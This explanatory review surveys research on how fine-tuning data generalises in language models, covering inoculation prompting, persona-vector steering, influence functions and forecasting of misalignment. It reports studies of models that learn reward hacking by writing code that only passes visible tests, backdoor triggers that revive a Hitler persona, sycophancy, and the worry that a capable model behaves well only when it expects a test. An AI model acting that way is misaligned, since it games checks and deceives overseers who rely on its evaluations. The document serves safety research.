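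Adding good data after the bad data worked better. Training GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.41 per cent with the Python instruction and nearly zero without it. A developer who tests a repaired model only with general questions could miss the remaining misalignment, so the tests should include prompts that resemble the suspect data.

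### Inoculation prompting, step by step

In 2025 two groups independently proposed a less intuitive remedy, asking for the unwanted behaviour during training, and both called it inoculation prompting. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried it on programming examples that cheat. For example, a training prompt might ask for a function that returns the largest number in a list and include a test with the list 3, 9, 4. The recorded answer would be a function that returns 9 for any list.

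Without inoculation, each training example of code that only passes the visible test makes the model more likely to write such code after an ordinary request. After many such examples, the model responds to ordinary requests this way.

With inoculation, the developer adds a sentence to the training request, asking for code that passes the given test and fails on everything else, but leaves the answer unchanged. Training then makes a cheating answer more probable after a request to cheat. Users' requests don't contain that sentence, so the model should write a function that also works on other inputs.

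Tan and colleagues propose that inoculation works because the request makes the answer less surprising. A model assigns each possible token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. If it gives the token in the training data a probability of p, the training step raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. If the cheating token has a probability of 0.05 after an ordinary request and 0.9 after a request to cheat, 1 − p falls from 0.95 to 0.1, and the model changes less.

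This cannot be the whole explanation, because inoculation also worked when the request had not made cheating much more likely. Wichers and colleagues used the base model Qwen 2 7B, which did not cheat when asked to before fine-tuning. With two of the four instructions they tried, a model trained only on cheating answers wrote more correct programs than it had before fine-tuning. It had probably learned from the examples how to follow instructions and write Python. Unrelated instructions, such as one to avoid another programming language, worked much worse.

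Inoculation can also separate two traits that always occur together. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematical answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When each training example included an instruction to speak Spanish, the fine-tuned model answered in English, often in capitals. Training prompts that described the model as a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced emergent misalignment from data on insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes, though the model still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset. In early tests, inoculation also gave some protection against subliminal learning. An instruction that mentioned only "an unusual token" disabled a backdoor, so the developer did not need to know the trigger.

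### Side effects and replications

How well inoculation works depends heavily on the instruction's wording. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on examples that praised users for correct solutions, which also taught it to agree with incorrect ones. Telling it during training to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced this effect, but "respond as if" worked much less well. Developers can compare instructions beforehand by measuring how strongly each brings out the behaviour in the original model. In four of five cases, the correlation between this measure and how well the instruction worked as an inoculation was between 0.57 and 0.90.

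Inoculation had no significant effect on the main task when the data contained no bad behaviour, but in one of two cases it made the model worse at following instructions in general. It also made two of six models more likely to comply with requests for the unwanted behaviour. Wichers and colleagues also saw signs that the protection weakens with longer training.

Replications in reinforcement learning have had mixed results. Jose and Stastny told Llama that cheating on its programming tasks was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but was about as well behaved elsewhere as models that had never cheated. Another replication they cite, by Golechha and colleagues (2026), found no measurable benefit in the models it tested.

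Jose and Stastny also tried to replace the instruction with about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model came to speak well of reward hacking and defended this view when challenged. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 per run against 0.25 to 0.36. Other documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical opinions, which the model adopted when it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than replace an existing one. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, midtraining documents reduced misconduct outside the fine-tuning subject about as much as inoculation prompting did, but those documents taught the model about a new marker instead of changing its view of something familiar.

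The most serious weakness of inoculation is that the model may still misbehave when given other prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The trained model gave misaligned answers when told it was a "maximally truth-seeking AI", a prompt that had no such effect on the original model. They also inoculated ten models against the Hitler persona by telling them during training to adopt an unexpected character when playing a role. Without a system prompt, seven of the ten called themselves Hitler in at most 1 per cent of answers. But the training instruction brought the persona back almost every time, and an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often did too.

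*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Prompts brought back more of the behaviour when they produced internal activity closer to that produced by the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity in wording did, which may be why a prompt with the opposite meaning can act as a trigger.

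Training a model on its own answers can reduce the problem. When GPT-4.1 learned from another model's examples to give false answers to trivia questions, repeating the inoculation prompt later made 21.6 per cent of its answers to the eight questions misaligned. When GPT-4.1 had written the examples itself, the rate was 11.6 per cent, and related prompts no longer had any effect. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers, so inoculation may leave fewer triggers there, although training on their own answers did not help every model that Dubiński and colleagues tested.

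### Preventative steering

A developer can also supply the unwanted trait inside the network instead of in the prompt. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed this in 2025, using what they called persona vectors. To compute one, the developer collects the model's internal activity on answers that show a trait, such as flattery, and on answers that do not. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the vector is the difference between the two averages:

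v = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

The developer computes v at several layers and keeps the vector that changes the model's behaviour most. Subtracting this vector while the model answers users can suppress the trait. Researchers also compare such vectors to predict how training on one value will affect others, as Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) did in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*.

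In preventative steering, the developer adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Suppose that a training example contains a flattering answer. Without steering, the parameters have to change until the model's own activity leads to flattery. With steering, each training step replaces the activity h at the chosen layer with

h + c × v

where c sets the strength. The added vector already pushes the model towards flattery, so the parameters have less to learn. In a simplified linear picture, if the examples call for a shift of a × v, the parameters learn only (a − c) × v. When the developer removes the vector, only that remainder is left. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) describes a typical run, in which the vector is fixed and only a small LoRA add-on learns. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 4,681 malicious answers took about 15 minutes on one specialised chip.

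In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested the method on three models. They fine-tuned each on examples of sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) or hallucination (inventing facts). Without steering, this raised the trait to between 89 and 100 per cent on their scale. The table shows how much of the trait remained at the highest steering strength, and how often the models complied with harmful requests on HarmBench, a test of refusals.

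| Model | Trait in the data | Trait left after steering | Harmful compliance, unsteered | Harmful compliance, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
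| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Steering left much more of the trait than the linear picture predicts, presumably because the models also learned it in other layers or along other directions. The main argument for the method is that general knowledge and coherence hardly changed. Subtracting the vector from the original models during use suppressed both traits more thoroughly but made Llama much less coherent in the hallucination test. The comparison is not quite fair, because the original models had not been fine-tuned on the bad examples.

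Unexpectedly, steering against hallucination reduced harmful compliance far more than it reduced hallucination. The hallucination data had apparently weakened the models' refusals, and steering may have prevented some of that damage. With steering against sycophancy, the larger Qwen model's compliance did not change on HarmBench but rose from 42 to 59 per cent on XSTest, another set of unsafe requests. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

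Preventative steering doesn't require finding the right sentence, but the developer still needs examples of the trait to compute its vector, just as inoculation requires a description of the trait. This is feasible for traits someone has already noticed, such as flattery or cheating. It is much harder when the data consists of numbers generated by another model whose preferences nobody knows.

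## Predicting behaviour from the training data

Researchers discovered most of the surprises described so far only after training and testing a model. Developers would like to predict such behaviour earlier, because training runs are expensive and a badly behaved model can do harm before anyone notices. They can already forecast loss well, because it falls regularly as models and datasets grow, even for filtered models. Behaviour is harder to forecast, and emergent misalignment surprised researchers who had chosen every example in the data themselves. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) compare training to industrial chemistry, except that AI developers control the ingredients without knowing the properties of the product.

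### Many solutions fit the same data

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests, and all the harmful requests in the training data are in English. The model could learn to refuse all harmful requests, or only those in English. Both rules fit every example, so the loss is the same for both, but only the first would lead the model to refuse a harmful request in Korean. The data underdetermines the solution, meaning it rules out many possibilities but leaves more than one.

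A developer who notices the gap can add Korean examples, but the remaining solutions will still differ somewhere, and the developer has to guess where. Tests have the same weakness, because they only separate solutions that answer the test questions differently. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that testing alone can't provide assurance that a widely used general-purpose system is safe.

Developers can still predict behaviour when many solutions fit the training data, provided that training reliably arrives at the same one and they find out which. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) offers some evidence that training does this. The researchers varied the learning schedule of a narrow fine-tuning run to look for a solution that fitted the data equally well without making the model broadly misaligned, but they didn't find a convincing one.

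### When learning favours the simpler solution

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues explain which solution might win with singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. The theory describes Bayesian learning, which begins with a probability for every possible setting of the parameters and updates these probabilities as data comes in. After n samples, the probability of the region around a given solution depends on its free energy, which is approximately

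F ≈ n × L + λ × log n

Here L is the solution's average loss and λ measures its complexity. The region with the lower free energy is more probable. A simple solution has a low λ because it still works after many small changes to the parameters, so it takes up more of the parameter space.

The first term grows in proportion to the number of samples, and the second grows much more slowly. A simpler but less accurate solution can therefore win while data is scarce and lose later. Take an invented case in which the simpler solution has a loss 0.001 higher than its rival's and a λ 10 lower. Learning favours it as long as

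n / log n < 10 / 0.001 = 10,000

which holds until about 117,000 samples.

| Samples | Advantage from simplicity (10 × log n) | Cost of the higher loss (0.001 × n) | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 92 | 10 | Simpler |
| 117,000 | 117 | 117 | Neither |
| 1,000,000 | 138 | 1,000 | More accurate |

These differences are logarithms of odds, so the formula predicts near certainty on either side of a fairly sudden switch.

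A language model sees far more than 117,000 samples, but the problem can remain if the simpler solution fails only in rare situations, because rare failures add almost nothing to the average loss. If it fails on one sample in a million, and each failure adds 1 to the loss on that sample, its average loss is only 0.000001 higher. With the same difference in λ, the switch then comes at about 190 million samples. This matters because developers often care most about how a model behaves in rare, dangerous situations.

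Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that good conduct involves many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a shortcut that handles most of the training examples may well be simpler. A model could then learn the shortcut even if the data specified good conduct perfectly. They add that compressing a finished model, for instance to run it on a phone, also trades some accuracy for simplicity.

The argument shows what could happen, but the theory may not carry over to real training. Gradient descent follows one path from one starting point and may not end in the most probable region. The formula leaves out smaller terms and holds only for large n. Fine-tuning begins from a model that already has strong tendencies, and in reinforcement learning the model's own actions affect the data it sees. A developer also can't use the formula to list the possible shortcuts, because estimating λ for a solution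 requires already having that solution.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one experiment in which real training followed the predicted order. Small transformers learning a regression task first approached a simpler solution, then moved to a more complex one with a lower loss. In this case, though, the simpler solution generalised and the complex one relied on memorisation, so a bias towards simplicity can help as well as harm. Its effect on alignment depends on whether good conduct or the shortcut is simpler, which the theory doesn't settle.

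### Influence functions

A more practical approach is to ask which training examples caused a behaviour. The direct way to find out is to remove an example and train again, but a developer can't do that for every document in a corpus. Influence functions estimate the answer from the finished model:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

In this formula, z is a training example, z′ is a text showing the behaviour, and each ∇L is a gradient of the loss. H, the Hessian, is a matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. The score is positive if learning from z also makes z′ more probable, so removing z should raise the loss on z′. Multiplying by H⁻¹ accounts for parameters moving further in directions where the loss is flat.

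The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss rises in every direction, which is usually untrue of large networks. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore interprets the score as how the model would respond if an example were given slightly more weight, rather than as a direct prediction of retraining without it. For large models, H is also too big to invert, so researchers use approximations.

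Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked three of these approximations against real retraining. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others on the same text without any sentence that contained a particular grammatical construction or supported a particular fact. They kept the test questions that a model answered correctly only when trained on the full text, since it had presumably learned those answers from the removed sentences. A good influence function should rank the removed sentences as the most influential on those answers.

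For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-ranked sentences came from the removed set. The figure was at most 30 per cent for reflexive pronouns such as "himself" and at most 35 per cent for facts. A keyword search scored 100 per cent on the pronouns, but it did worse than the best influence function on facts and on two of the other three constructions.

Some of the apparent mistakes were reasonable. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn to write "The boy hurt himself". For facts from Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19 per cent mentioned both. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on facts by only three to four points. In one case, removing them helped, because a model that had read less about Warsaw no longer confused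 it with Prague when asked for the Czech capital. The effect of a text can depend on what else is in the corpus, which makes it hard to attribute a behaviour to single examples.

Researchers use influence functions to explain finished training runs, and can also add up the influence scores to predict what would happen if they retrained the model on part of its data. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) describes the usual test, the linear datamodelling score, which is the correlation between these predictions and the results of actual retraining on several subsets. But the formula requires the trained parameters, so researchers can't use it to assess a dataset until someone has trained a model on it.

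### Scoring data with probes and persona vectors

Another way to connect data with behaviour, which takes less compute, is to compare the model's internal activity on each. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, applied this to OLMo 2, an open model whose developers also published its training data. Its post-training included direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. After this stage, the model complied with some harmful requests if they came with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit, which nobody had intended. They discovered this by grouping changes in the model's answers with the training pairs that pushed in similar directions, then reading the groups.

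To trace the cause, they computed a vector for the behaviour from harmful and harmless answers, much like a persona vector. They computed another for each of the 378,341 training pairs, from the difference in internal activity between the preferred and the rejected answer. They then ranked the pairs by

score = (v_behaviour · v_pair) / (‖v_behaviour‖ × ‖v_pair‖)

which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Many of the top pairs had the wrong label, with a harmful answer preferred to a refusal. The table shows how often the model complied after retraining without the top-ranked pairs, compared with 7.6 per cent before.

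| How the pairs were ranked | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| By gradients, in a relative of influence functions | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| By a language model's rating of toxicity | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| By internal activity | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% |

The activity method gave the best result only when the most pairs were removed, but it cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the language model. Swapping the labels of 30,000 pairs lowered compliance further, to 1.7 per cent. Removing all data from four of the models that had written the answers lowered it to 1.2 per cent.

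This method also explains a run only after it has finished, because the behaviour vector requires answers from the trained model. The retraining makes the explanation much more convincing, though Xiao and Aranguri tested it on only one behaviour in one family of models.

Developers can use persona vectors to predict, before fine-tuning, how the training data will change a model's traits. They take the vector for a trait such as flattery and measure how far the model's activity on the proposed training answers points along it. Xiao and Aranguri report that the original work on persona vectors found strong correlations between this score and the change in the trait after training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors from early in the pretraining of OLMo 3 could still steer the finished assistant, so developers may be able to begin such checks long before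 post-training.

However, a prediction can correlate well with how training affects different questions without showing which dataset is more dangerous. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) calculated how the first step of fine-tuning on insecure code would change the probability of misaligned answers to a range of questions. These predictions correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the changes that followed over up to 375 steps, but most of this correlation arose because some questions were easier to influence than others, whatever the data. The probability of misaligned answers also rose, on average, after training on the same code with an educational purpose. When the models wrote freely, those trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for those trained on the educational version.

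### Forecasting runs that have not happened

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues tested whether value representations could predict the side effects of teaching a model a value. They trained four base models, by two methods, on 49 values from Claude's constitution, one value at a time, and measured how each training run affected 66 values. If a model acted on a value in a share a of test scenarios before training and a′ afterwards, the effect was

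G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the share rose, and (a′ − a) / a if it fell

A rise from 60 to 80 per cent gives 0.5, half of the possible gain.

They then tried to predict the ranking of these effects from the base models alone. Comparing written descriptions of the values was almost useless, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Comparing the model's internal activity on answers that supported or opposed each value worked best, with a correlation of 0.45. No similarity measure could have exceeded about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on one value can affect a second value more than training on the second affects the first.

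This counts as prediction because the representations don't depend on the results of training. But a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in rank, so a developer couldn't rely on it for a particular pair of values. The representations may be more useful for comparing whole sets of values. Liu and colleagues trained models on 64 sets of six values and inserted a message contradicting those values into the models' conversations. Models trained on sets with more similar representations tended to keep to their values better, with a correlation of 0.43.

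In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the harmful effects of fine-tuning. Their benchmark covers 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. For each combination, the task is to predict whether fine-tuning will make the failure significantly more common, and by a larger margin than harmless fine-tuning does.

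Their forecaster combines four numbers in a simple statistical model (a logistic regression). The first two are how often the failure in question emerged in other training runs and how often the original model already shows it. The third is a rating from a language model, which searches the dataset and judges how coherently it pushes towards that failure. The fourth is the highest such rating for any of the failures. The researchers fitted the forecaster on results from weaker models, then tested it on five stronger models and on datasets not used in the fitting.

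The forecaster achieved an AUROC of 0.801, which means that, given one case where the failure emerged and one where it did not, it would assign the first a higher probability about 80 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Seventeen leading language models that only read samples of the data and made a forecast scored between 48 and 65 per cent. Models forecasting the effects of their own training did slightly worse than chance.

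The probabilities themselves improved less. Failures emerged in about 22 per cent of the test cases, so a forecaster that always predicted 22 per cent would have a mean squared error of 0.172, compared with 0.134 for the new method. The method also relied almost entirely on the highest rating for any failure, so it seems better at recognising data that corrupts a model generally than at predicting how the model will go wrong.

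The datasets had only 1,000 examples, and the researchers measured failures with multiple-choice questions. Models trained on ordinary chat data filtered by the forecaster's ratings usually did better on such questions, but an audit of open conversations showed no clear benefit. A forecaster that reads the data would also presumably miss subliminal learning.

### Chance differences between runs

Even a perfect understanding of the data would leave some uncertainty, because training is partly random. A number called the seed usually determines the starting parameters and the order of the examples, and two runs with different seeds produce different models. If a dataset causes a failure in three runs out of ten, the best forecast from the data alone is a 30 per cent chance of failure in the next run.

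Experiments so far suggest that chance can cause large differences between training runs. Jose and Stastny's misalignment scores varied noticeably between runs with the same kind of training. The rates in Nadaf's runs on insecure code differed by a factor of almost three, though some of this variation comes from sampling only 400 answers per model. Chance is a particular problem for influence functions, because removing one example from a large corpus may change a model less than changing the seed does. Sindlinger and colleagues cite evidence of this sensitivity to the seed but had the resources for only one seed themselves. Their paired models also saw the data in different orders, so luck may explain why only one model in a pair answered some questions correctly.

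Many of the pretraining experiments described earlier also used a single run for each setting. Repeating a small version of a run with several random seeds would show how much a developer can hope to predict, and would take much less compute than repeating the full run.

### Hopes for a science of generalisation

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues believe that alignment requires a mathematical science of how data shapes a model's internal structure and how that structure determines its behaviour. They want researchers to learn to identify the structure in trained models, and then to shape it by putting chosen patterns into the data. They acknowledge the objection that machine learning has come this far by trial and error, but reply that steam engines did too, until higher pressures led to fatal accidents and engineers needed thermodynamics to make them safe. The comparison gives a good reason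 to want such a science, but it doesn't show that one is possible for neural networks.

A related proposal, developmental cognitive interpretability, would describe models in terms of motives and goals and predict how each stage of training changes them. Its proponents have tried this with small agents that learned to find one coloured shape in a maze and then a different one. They gave each of the 24 combinations of shape and colour a score s, and modelled the agent's choice between two of them as

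P(i rather than j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

The 24 scores captured the agent's choices between all 276 possible pairs well. The researchers could also predict the scores, and so the choices, for training sequences they had not used to develop the method. Developers need this kind of prediction, but language models have far more possible motives than this agent, and the proponents have yet to show that the method works for such models.

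### Inspecting and correcting training as it proceeds

Another approach is to monitor what a model is learning and intervene during training. The simplest way to monitor it is to test it at intervals. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, which suggests that misalignment is hard to forecast from the data alone. But the models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned. In most cases, stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept over 90 per cent of the performance on the task.

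Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes a much more detailed form of control. Goodfire, a company that sells tools for examining models, wants to see what each training example would teach and let developers accept only part of it. Its example is a text that solves arithmetic problems in the voice of a pirate. Ordinary training would teach the model both arithmetic and pirate speech. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to break the update into recognisable features, and estimates the effect on feature i as the average over the text's tokens of

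fᵢ(t) × (dᵢ · g(t))

where fᵢ(t) is the feature's activity at token t, dᵢ is its direction and g(t) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's activity there. A developer could then keep the arithmetic and reject the pirate.

Goodfire says that simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails because the model learns the same thing another way. It says other algorithms avoid this, and names gradient routing and preventative steering among its inspirations. On its product page *Large Language Models*, Goodfire claims to have reduced invented facts in Google's Gemma 3 12B by 58 per cent, using probes to provide the rewards in reinforcement learning. The probes read a frozen copy of the model, so the model being trained couldn't earn rewards by changing its internal activity to fool them. This is encouraging, but it is a company's description of its own product and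 concerns a problem developers already knew about.

Goodfire admits that its techniques so far shape only fairly simple behaviours. The meaning of a feature can drift during training, and long reinforcement learning runs produce more activity than current tools can interpret. Using these tools to train a model can also undermine their use in checking it, because training may make a problem undetectable to the tool that guided it. Goodfire suggests using different tools for training and checking, but notes that the most successful ones share assumptions about how models represent information, so they may miss the same problems.

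### Doubts about highly capable models

Some researchers doubt that anyone can understand generalisation well enough to rely on it, and would rather work on safeguards around the model and on policy. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reject the extreme version of this view because researchers have already found interpretable structure in large models. But they concede that the understanding needed for safety may be unattainable.

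Underdetermination is also harder to resolve in a highly capable model. A model with good values can fit the same training data and pass the same evaluations as one that behaves well because it expects a test. They would behave differently only when the second was confident that nobody was checking, which developers can't easily arrange. Forecasts based on past training runs may not help, because weaker models may never have used this strategy. The stronger models in the *Alignment Forecasting* test included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which are well behind the leading models of 2026, so the test provides little evidence about this case.

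Inspecting the training could in principle reveal the difference, but only if the tools can detect the relevant motive and someone recognises it among thousands of other features. The external safeguards that doubters propose instead can work without a full account of what the model has learned, but their designers still have to predict what it might try to do.
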